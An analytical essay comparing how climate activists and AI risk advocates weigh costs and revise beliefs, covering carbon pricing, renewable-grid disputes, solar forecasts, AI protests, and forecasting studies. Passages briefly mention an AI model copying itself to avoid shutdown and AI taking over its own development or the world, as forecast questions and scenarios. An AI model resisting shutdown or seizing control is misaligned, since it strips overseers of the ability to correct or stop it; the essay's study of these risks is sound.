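Activists have argued with economists about how much it costs to cut emissions and how much that cost should matter. People often confuse these two questions. An accountant could check the factual claim that replacing a coal plant will cost $50 million, but could not refute the judgement that we should replace it whatever the cost. A sacred value directly affects the judgement. It can also distort the factual claim, because people who refuse to make a trade-off often persuade themselves that none exists.

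An activist who thinks money should play no part in deciding how warm the planet gets still has a reason to care about cost, since a government that spends less on each tonne of emissions it cuts can afford to cut more. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) separates the choice of a target from the means of enforcing it. A country could set its limit on moral or scientific grounds, rather than at the level of pollution economists consider ideal, and then look for the cheapest way to meet it.

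### Paying for the right to pollute

Blinder (1987), in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, gave the economists' standard advice. A government can charge a fee for each tonne of pollution, or it can issue a limited number of permits and let companies trade them. Both methods cost less than ordering every company to make a fixed cut. Suppose two factories must cut 100 tonnes between them, and that each tonne costs $20 to cut at the first factory and $80 at the second. If each cuts 50 tonnes, the total cost is

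50 × $20 + 50 × $80 = $5,000.

If the second factory can pay the first to make both cuts, the cost of cutting 100 tonnes falls from $5,000 to $2,000, at $20 a tonne. The air is just as clean, and the $3,000 saved would pay for cutting another 150 tonnes if the first factory still emitted that much.

Many environmentalists found pollution taxes and permits repugnant. In *Selling Environmental Indulgences*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (1994) compared them to the indulgences that the medieval church sold to sinners. Beder (1996) summarises his objections in *Ethics of Tradeable Pollution Rights*. Goodin argued that governments have no right to sell permission to damage nature, because they do not own it, and that permission should not go to whoever can pay most. He objected that a fee, unlike a fine, suggests that polluting is acceptable for anyone who pays. He also argued that if pollution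 wrongs nature itself, paying other people cannot put it right.

The philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar case in *The New York Times* on 15 December 1997, days after governments had agreed on the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts elsewhere. Sandel argued that this was like letting people pay to litter, and that it would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that later agreements would depend on. Economists sent the newspaper angry letters. Sandel later conceded that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, but still objected to rich countries paying to avoid changing wasteful habits.

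Defenders of trading have answers to most of these objections. The climate responds to the total amount of carbon dioxide, wherever it comes from, so a cut in India does as much good as one in Ohio. Unlike indulgences, which did not limit how much people could sin, a cap limits how much companies can pollute, and a company that buys a permit takes it from somebody else. Heutel and Kelleher cite the reply that a permit can grant a right to use the atmosphere without making anyone its owner. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* also rejects the claim that permits unfairly favour the rich. That claim seems harder to dismiss when countries trade, because a poor country may accept a bad deal for lack of a better one. Resources' *One Economist's Thoughts about Moral Concerns over Cap and Trade* compares this worry to the one about a poor farmer selling a kidney to a rich person.

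One objection rests on the factual claim that prices drive out better motives. In a study of childcare centres, parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Heutel and Kelleher found mixed evidence for the same effect in environmental cases. In one experiment on a shared resource, an outside rule made people more selfish, but in another, a small fine made them less so. People who had to pay a tax on their rubbish supported it more after it took effect. Ordinary regulations might also drive out good motives, for instance if drivers who had to buy electric cars felt free to be careless about the environment in other ways. An activist who opposes carbon markets for this reason is making a reasonable guess that later research could overturn.

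Much of the early opposition to pollution fees may have come from not knowing the economists' argument rather than from refusing to consider it. Around 1980 the political scientist Steven Kelman interviewed environmentalists, congressional staff and industry lobbyists who worked on pollution policy, and hardly any could explain why economists expected fees to cut pollution more cheaply.

### Acid rain

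The movement was always divided over pollution markets. According to Green Left's *Selling the air*, Fred Krupp and the economist Dan Dudek of the Environmental Defense Fund devised a plan in the late 1980s for trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. President George H. W. Bush made trading the centrepiece of the acid rain programme in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The government capped emissions from power stations and gave most of the permits to their owners.

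Other environmentalists were appalled. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Trading away the Earth* (1996) objected that American law had for the first time established a "right" to pollute. Green Left complained that the largest polluters received the most permits. This was true, because the government based each company's share on its past record. Green Left's objection is about fairness, and a government can meet it by selling the permits instead of giving them away.

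Sulphur emissions from power stations fell by about 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though the stations generated more electricity from coal. The cuts also cost much less than industry and government had predicted. Permit trading explains only part of the saving, because cheaper rail transport had let many power stations switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. By then, people who had expected companies to buy their way out of cleaning up had good evidence that a strict cap prevents this. Someone who thought it wrong to sell permits to pollute at all could accept this evidence and still object.

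### Washington State's carbon tax

In November 2016 voters in Washington State voted on Initiative 732, which would have created the first carbon tax in the United States. Yoram Bauman, a Seattle economist, designed it to appeal to conservatives. The tax would have reached $25 a tonne in 2018, adding about 25 cents to a gallon of petrol, and risen to $100 over 40 years. It was meant to be revenue-neutral. The roughly $2 billion it raised each year would have paid for a one-point cut in the sales tax, lower business taxes for manufacturers, and rebates of up to $1,500 a year for 460,000 low-income households.

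About 42% of voters supported Washington State's proposed carbon tax. Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax* reports that the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Climate Solutions and 350 Seattle declined to back it. Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 social justice and community groups, opposed it. Audubon, which protects birds, was the only large environmental organisation to campaign for it. The climate scientist James Hansen also urged people to vote yes.

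Environmentalists helped to defeat I-732, a version of the policy that economists most often recommend, but the reasons they gave were mostly about fairness, money and tactics. The case therefore seems to be a weaker example for critics of the movement than it first appears. The think tank Sightline, which stayed neutral, checked many of these reasons in *Weighing the Critiques of CarbonWA's I-732* (2016).

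| Objection | Kind of reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor communities and people of colour had no part in designing the tax | Fairness | True, as Sightline agreed |
| Some poor families would lose money | Fairness, resting on a factual claim | About 340,000 low-income families would not have qualified for rebates, and some would have lost tens of dollars a year or more |
| The state would lose revenue | Factual claim | A loss of about $200 million a year on the state's forecast, or nearly $80 million on Sightline's |
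| The tax would pay for no clean energy | Factual claim about what works | Sightline thought a high enough carbon price would redirect private investment |
| A broader coalition was preparing a better plan | Tactics | Voters rejected that plan in 2018 |

The Sierra Club (2016) mainly cited the complaints about consultation, green investment and lost revenue. It chose "Do Not Support" over outright opposition, and some of its Washington members had worked hard for the tax. None of these objections was to carbon pricing itself. Sightline found that both sides wanted large polluters to pay a steadily rising price for every tonne they emit.

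Later events confirm this. In 2021 the state legislature created a carbon market that spends its revenue on clean energy and other climate projects, with at least 35% going to projects that benefit the communities most exposed to pollution. When opponents tried to repeal it in 2024, more than 575 organisations defended it, according to Pacific Environment's *Washington voters protect Climate Commitment Act* (2024). About 62% of voters chose to keep it, and environmental groups applauded the result, as Canary Media's *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law* reported. Activists who believed that no price should be put on the atmosphere should have disliked this market at least as much as Bauman's tax, because it lets companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon.

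Some opponents did make doubtful claims in 2016. Aiko Schaefer, who coordinated Front and Centered, said that the initiative was "written on backs of poor people", but Sightline calculated that it would do more to make the state's taxes fairer to poor people than any measure in 40 years. Schaefer was partly worried, legitimately, that lost revenue would lead to cuts in schools and services, but the rebates were worth far more to most low-income families than Sightline's estimate of the loss. The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State* argued that a revenue-neutral tax could not deliver the necessary green investment. Sightline replied that utilities in the Pacific Northwest already invested about $4 billion a year, and that a carbon price would push them to spend it on clean power. Sightline was probably right about wind and solar farms, though it agreed that a price alone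 would do too little for public transport or home insulation.

#### Did the activists' refusal matter?

The coalition's own measure, Initiative 1631, is a rough test of whether the tax would have passed with the groups' support. It set a lower carbon price, starting at $15 a tonne, and spent the money on clean energy and affected communities. The groups campaigned for it together, but it lost by 56% to 44%, winning only about two points more than the tax had won without them. The test is rough because opponents, mostly oil companies, spent over $31 million in 2018, compared with $1.4 million in 2016.

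In *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019), Anderson, Marinescu and Shor compared the 2016 and 2018 votes precinct by precinct. They estimated that the campaigns cut support for a carbon tax by 20 percentage points from the level in surveys. Voters' ideology, measured by their votes on other initiatives, explained 90% of the differences between precincts. In the average precinct, the main objection was to higher energy prices. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version and liberals the 2018 one, so Bauman was right that returning the money would attract some conservatives, but there were too few of them to pass the tax.

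It seems unlikely, then, that activists alone defeated the tax. If they did, they delayed carbon pricing in Washington by more than five years, since the state's carbon market didn't start until 2023. That would have been a serious tactical mistake by people who were willing to make trade-offs.

### Moral conviction and sensitivity to cost

Even if activists accept carbon prices, their convictions might make them careless about what a policy costs or how much it achieves. To test this, researchers would need to know how a person's support for a policy changes with both. A simple model is

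support = a − b × cost + c × tonnes cut,

where b shows how much cost puts her off and c how much she values each tonne. The ratio c/b is the most she would pay for a tonne.

Suppose Anna and Ben dislike cost equally, but Anna values each tonne of emissions cut three times as much as Ben does. She will support many expensive policies that he opposes, and she might look indifferent to cost in a poll that covers only expensive policies. Her choices are consistent, because she would still choose the cheaper of two policies that cut the same amount. Carla supports anything called climate action, whether it cuts a thousand tonnes or a million, so her c is close to zero. She is making a mistake by her own standards, because a person who cares about the climate should want the larger cut.

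People with no particular cause also behave like Carla. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews a large survey in which Americans would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. In another study, people would pay about 20% more for a car safety device that reduced their risk three times as much. Baron also found that people let the cost of a public good influence their judgement of its benefit, although they were asked about the benefit so that it could be compared with the cost. Insensitivity among activists would therefore be evidence for premise 2 only if it were greater than other people's.

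Political scientists already have a suitable method. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked about 8,500 people in four countries to choose between pairs of imaginary climate agreements, and support fell as the cost to households rose. Researchers could offer activists pairs of policies that vary in cost and in tonnes cut, and compare people with strong and weak moral convictions about the climate. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The closest evidence comes from the ecospirituality surveys, in which people who identified as environmentalists said they would give up more jobs and pay more tax to stop a damaging project, but that result cannot distinguish an Anna from a Carla.

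Opponents of climate and conservation policy may have the same difficulty with trade-offs. *Conservation lessons from taboos and trolley problems* (Schwartz, 2021) describes American ranchers for whom grazing on public land became a matter of freedom and identity. Offering such ranchers money to protect wildlife may offend them, just as putting a price on old-growth forest offends some environmentalists.

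### The argument over all-renewable grids

People have argued just as heatedly over what a clean energy system would cost. Many activists want all energy to come from renewable sources, and for years their favourite authority was Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer who also opposes nuclear power. In *Low-cost solution to the grid reliability problem* (2015), Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues simulated an American energy system in the 2050s that ran almost entirely on wind, water and sunlight, with electric or hydrogen-powered transport and industry. They matched supply to demand every 30 seconds over six simulated years and found no blackouts. Electricity cost about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, much less than electricity from fossil fuels if you count the damage from air pollution and warming.

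Twenty-one researchers disagreed in *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power* (Clack, Qvist and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that such a system was possible in theory, but found modelling errors and implausible assumptions in Jacobson's paper. The most striking was that his supporting data implied a maximum hydropower output of about 145 gigawatts, but one of the graphs showed more than 1,300. Jacobson answered that this was an assumption, not an error, because operators could add turbines to existing dams and release the same water faster.

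The paper's own figures show what that would involve. Hydropower supplied 2,413 terawatt-hours over 52,548 hours, so its average output was

2,413,000 GWh ÷ 52,548 h ≈ 46 GW.

At 1,300 gigawatts, the dams would release water at about 28 times the average rate and use up a year's supply in under two weeks. Clack and colleagues objected that the model treated the rebuilding as free when it would cost a great deal, and that such releases would break environmental limits on the rivers. They also noted that the plan needed 514.6 terawatt-hours of underground heat storage, about 125,000 times the capacity of the largest existing site. These are serious problems for the paper's claim that costs would be low.

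Jacobson also questioned the critics' motives, writing in EcoWatch that most of them had at some point promoted, studied, advised on or worked in nuclear power, fossil fuels or carbon capture. Several had disclosed money from energy companies, including ExxonMobil, so readers had reason to check their work carefully. But anyone could compare the 145 gigawatts with the 1,300, regardless of who had paid for the research.

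In September 2017 Jacobson sued Clack and the National Academy of Sciences, which had published both papers, for $10 million. He dropped the case in February 2018, two days after a hearing that had gone badly for him. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *Jacobson v. Clack*, an appeals court in 2024 upheld orders for him to pay $428,723 and $75,000 towards the defendants' legal costs, and observed that he had been asking judges to settle a scientific debate. Suing a critic is a very clear sign that a scientist is attached to a conclusion. But this was one man's conduct, and activists who quoted the 2015 paper could hardly have been expected to check its hydropower assumptions.

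The critics also qualified their argument. One of them had worked on an earlier study that found the United States could cut emissions from electricity by 80% at a reasonable cost. The group thought the remaining 20% would be much harder to cut without nuclear power, carbon capture or some other source that can run on demand. They said renewables might play a much greater role with experience, according to UC San Diego's *Fighting Global Warming and Climate Change Requires a Broad Energy Portfolio* (2017).

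Jacobson, the best-known optimist about renewable energy, was too pessimistic about batteries. He and his colleagues left stationary batteries out of their plan because they cost more than other kinds of storage. They have since become so cheap that California alone had installed more than 15 gigawatts of them by 2025, while underground heat storage is still rare. But they mostly store power for a few hours, so they have not solved the problem of two windless weeks in winter.

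### Solar power became cheaper than the experts expected

Official forecasters did worse than the activists on solar power. For a 2022 study of energy costs, published in *Joule*, Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large economic models that governments and the UN's climate panel use to estimate the cost of cutting emissions.

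| | Fall per year | Fall over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
| Most optimistic projection | under 6% | under 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

Way and colleagues based their own forecasts on Wright's law, which says that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. For solar panels, the figure is about 20%. The world's solar capacity grew from about 40 gigawatts in 2010 to about 720 in 2020, a little over four doublings, so the rule implies that costs fell by about 60%. The actual fall was larger, but this estimate is much closer to it than the average model's. Way and colleagues forecast that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even without counting climate damage.

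Forecasts of how much solar power the world would install were no better. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that in 2016. Greenpeace predicted 921 gigawatts by 2030, which many people thought absurd, but the world already had 1,419 by the end of 2023, as *The Economist* pointed out in 2024. The agency says its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not predictions, but governments and investors often used them as predictions.

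The costs of solar power and batteries have kept falling. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar farms at 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90% less than in 2010. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that the average battery pack cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, compared with more than $1,000 in 2010. Packs for storing grid electricity averaged $70 per kilowatt-hour.

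An activist who said in 2010 that solar power would soon undercut coal would have been right. The data supported her even then, since solar panels had been getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate since the 1970s. But she would have sounded like someone denying a trade-off because she could not bear to face it, and economists who told her to be realistic would have been wrong by a wide margin. An optimistic claim about costs is therefore poor evidence of wishful thinking until somebody has compared it with the data.

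Greenpeace may not have read those data any better than the agency did. It also expected solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to boil water, to become a major source of power by 2020, but they remain a niche technology. A group that is hopeful about every renewable technology will be right about whichever one succeeds. So the solar forecasts show that activists could be committed and still be more accurate than the experts, but they don't show that commitment improved the activists' judgment.

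Activists also helped to make their prediction come true. The early German subsidies they had campaigned for gave manufacturers enough demand to expand and cut their costs. In 2000, each tonne of emissions avoided through these subsidies cost hundreds of euros, so an analyst comparing solar with other ways of cutting emissions would have called them a waste of money. The analyst would have been right about the cost of those tonnes but missed how much cheaper the subsidies made later ones. Economists recognise this kind of benefit, and it is a good argument for subsidising a new technology as well as taxing carbon. It also makes the demand for green investment in Washington look more reasonable than it did in 2016.

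The record gives less support to activists who say that the whole transition will pay for itself. Steel, cement and long-distance flights are still expensive to clean up, and new power lines cost money even when solar panels are cheap. Wright's law also works much better for mass-produced goods than for large projects built one at a time, and nuclear reactors in the West have mostly become more expensive with experience.

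## Commitment and openness to evidence among AI risk advocates

Premise 3 is that people who warn about AI hold, or will come to hold, commitments like those of climate activists. There seems to be no published survey of how fused AI campaigners feel with their cause, whether they hold any value they would refuse to trade for money, or what they would give up for the cause. The available evidence is less direct and comes from surveys of researchers, news reports about protesters, and the records of prominent advocates who have revised their forecasts or changed their minds about remedies.

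### Surveys of people who worry about AI

A survey of alignment researchers by Berg and others is the nearest thing to a measure of commitment. It covered personality, values and moral foundations (broad concerns, such as liberty or loyalty, on which people base moral judgements). Respondents broadly supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The team trained a statistical model to predict who supported this, and a person's liberty score was the most useful predictor. Support for a pause is therefore related to people's values. But the model used only personality and values, so it can't show whether values still matter among people who see AI as equally dangerous.

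*Why They're Worried* (2023) is based on interviews with experts who signed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. Its questions included whether a moratorium was necessary, whether it would happen, and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than malicious use. These questions concern beliefs, and interviewees such as the computer scientists Andrew Barto and Moshe Vardi are not full-time campaigners.

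According to its statement of values, PauseAI wants AI to benefit humanity "or not at all". This rules out only AI that doesn't benefit humanity, which few people would defend, though it sounds like a refusal to make trade-offs. The group also wants members to make friends and feel at home. This is probably more important, because someone whose friends all belong to PauseAI has more to lose by deciding that a pause is a bad idea. But the same is true of many clubs, and nobody has measured whether it affects what PauseAI's members believe.

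In Hornsey's Australian study, people who became more willing to protest tended to develop stronger moral convictions afterwards. AI campaigns are growing fast, so researchers could find out whether the same thing happens to their members, and a survey now would at least provide a baseline.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and resignations

In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michael Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that he wanted to do something harder to ignore.

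Some protesters have since broken the law. On 10 August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). The same month, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, reported to jail to serve 14 days over a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described the sentence as the first of its kind. Supporters called her the "Rosa Parks of AI" (International Business Times UK, *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

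Other people have given up jobs or money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, a split that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls dramatic. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

Devoted actors would behave like this, but so would people who had simply done the sums. Suppose a protester thinks that her blockade lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit is

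8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives,

and two weeks in jail is a small price for that. She would be making a trade-off, whereas a devoted actor refuses to make one. To tell them apart, you would have to show her good evidence that blockades don't work and see whether she stopped.

Most advocates have done nothing of the kind. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, December 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. Several groups, including PauseAI, forbid illegal activity. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Advocates may doubt that these tactics work, or they may be less certain of disaster than they sound. Either way, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that devoted actors are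 common among them.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, but they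 reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old.

Condemning a firebombing is easy for a campaign group, so such statements reveal little about its members. How an organisation responds when one of its own people goes too far is a better sign. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. People had been sharing podcast clips in which Sherman said that anyone who understood the AI race ought to respond by burning down the labs. He later said he regretted the words and had meant shutting the technology down.

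Anyone can post on a public chat server, so the 34 messages are weak evidence about PauseAI's members. Many of the people who cheered the attack online were outside AI safety circles, and people in those circles quickly condemned it. Still, a belief that everyone will die unless somebody acts could appeal to a violent person, and groups that spread that belief have a reason to watch for such people.

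### An eight-week argument about the risk

The best-documented test of how advocates treat evidence is an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). The institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views.

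Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |
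| Average estimate before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average estimate after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

A sixth sceptic raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, but arguments account for little of that. Of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to discuss regulation. One participant went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Only one of the six cited something like an argument, saying they now better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared.

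The concerned group was, if anything, more flexible than the sceptics. More than half of its members moved towards the sceptics' view and none moved away, while the sceptics' average fell slightly, away from the concerned group's. Neither group moved much, so if a lack of movement is a sign of zeal, the sceptics showed it too, even though they had no cause to defend.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either. The two sides seem to have started from different worldviews. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and to what has happened to less intelligent animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Eight weeks of discussion produced few new facts that would help show which worldview was right.

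Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative a crux could be with a concerned person at 25%. She sees a 20% chance that the answer will be reassuring. If it is, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. Her figures are consistent, since

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

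One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics agreed that such a finding would worry them more, and the concerned group agreed that its absence would worry them less. On average, though, they expected the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5. A standard like this, set in advance, would expose bias later if 2030 arrived without such a finding and the concerned participants kept their old estimates, despite having said they would be less worried.

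Another good crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could reflect identity-protective reasoning, in which people wait for their friends' approval before changing their own views. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information.

The experiment has a serious limitation as a test of premise 3. The concerned participants were researchers, and the organisers had chosen them partly because they were good at discussing their views calmly. People who blockade offices might have behaved differently.

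#### The institute's results in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will change society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. People apparently tend to revise their views slowly, even over nine months of rapid progress and when they are not campaigning for anything.

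The superforecasters probably moved further because they had more to correct. In 2022 they expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in 2025. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across 38 questions on AI and other risks.

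Experts and superforecasters now agree about some dangers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gives 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In 2023, the concerned group gave twice the higher figure for a much worse disaster. Strongly worried advocates are therefore still outliers among experts, though they are much closer to the median expert than they were to the sceptics.

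### Forecasts revised in both directions

Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which in April 2025 published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. He and his co-author Eli Lifland have a longer public record of changing their minds than almost any other advocates. The table shows the dates by which each thought AI had an even chance of matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which uses the 18-month shift in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

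| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their forecast dates later during 2025, when progress was slower than in their AI 2027 scenario. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity, and the project's team complained that the coverage implied they had once been confident about 2027. In February 2026, the two men reviewed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about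 75%.

The largest recent change came in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was doing much of the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They all now think AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They acknowledged that their model had been wrong and could not yet explain why.

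The record doesn't show that Kokotajlo and Lifland accept alarming news more readily than reassuring news. Kokotajlo pushed his date back by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. This was at least as large as the change that followed METR's report, although that change concerned a slightly different milestone. Lifland may have been too slow to accept alarming news. He revised his date five times between 2021 and April 2025 and made it earlier every time. The direction of an honest revision should be unpredictable, so such a long run suggests that he was reacting too little. One reason is that he suspected people drawn to AI safety of favouring early dates, and discounted their views.

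*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that most of the named forecasters who changed their predicted dates for AGI during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The forecasters may have been responding to the same events or copying one another.

These beliefs are about how soon powerful AI will arrive, whereas Premise 2 is about remedies. Someone can revise a date every quarter without reconsidering whether a pause would work. Forecasters also earn their reputations by being accurate, and most campaigners don't. Stop AI has no comparable record of revising its claim that nobody can ever control a superintelligent system.

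### The counterparts of nuclear power, geoengineering and adaptation

For a fair comparison with the climate cases, there have to be remedies for AI risk that some advocates reject.

| Climate remedy | AI counterpart | What opponents fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Working inside or with AI companies | It strengthens companies that nobody should trust |
| Geoengineering | Technical fixes that make AI systems safer | They weaken the case for a pause |
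| Adaptation | Preparing society for advanced AI | It amounts to giving up on prevention |

#### Working with the companies

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned not to trust industry after companies such as Exxon lied about fossil fuels. He objected to colleagues who see some AI companies as good and others as bad, because all the companies are in the same race. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

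Filan was one of 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). Some of them said that supporting the leading companies was one of the movement's mistakes, because it had led to a race. Others said the same of the call for a pause, which they thought unhelpful. The sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic, so it probably understates support for drastic measures.

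Supporters of working inside AI companies can point out that safety researchers have won computing power for alignment research. OpenAI's record shows how to test such a claim. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that it had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The evidence changed his mind about OpenAI, but he still favored working inside an AI company and joined Anthropic.

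Kokotajlo did change his mind about the remedy. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and left after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research there, has also changed his position. In 2023 he argued that companies could greatly reduce the risk by committing to stop at specified danger levels, though he thought an enforced global pause would reduce it further. In November 2026 he warned that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses his predictions as a reaction to METR's report.

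These people responded to evidence, but all of them became more critical of the companies or more supportive of a pause. This could be because campaigning hardened their views or because the news was bad. It would be clearer evidence of openness if a prominent supporter of a pause came to favour working with the companies after the companies kept an expensive promise.

The comparison with nuclear power is also weak because researchers can count a reactor's deaths and emissions, but nobody can rerun the past decade without Anthropic to see whether the race would have been slower. Komanoff's distinction between building new reactors and closing old ones is still useful. Someone may think founding another AI company was a mistake and still want careful people working at the companies that exist. An advocate who also opposes working at them needs a second argument, such as that safety staff make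 a reckless company look respectable.

#### Technical fixes

Some campaigners doubt that technical safety work can achieve much yet. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal for donations to PauseAI, predicts that the only meaningful technical safety work will come after a pause, with outside regulators in charge. Taken literally, this prediction would be false if a company that had not paused developed even one important safety technique, but people could still dispute whether that technique was "meaningful".

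PauseAI cannot reject technical work altogether, because its pause is supposed to last until developers know how to build AI safely, and learning that requires research. Alignment research is unlike solar geoengineering, which would mask warming without removing its cause. A method that reliably made AI systems pursue the right goals would remove much of the danger itself. A partial fix is more like geoengineering, since it might make a system look safe enough to release without making it safe.

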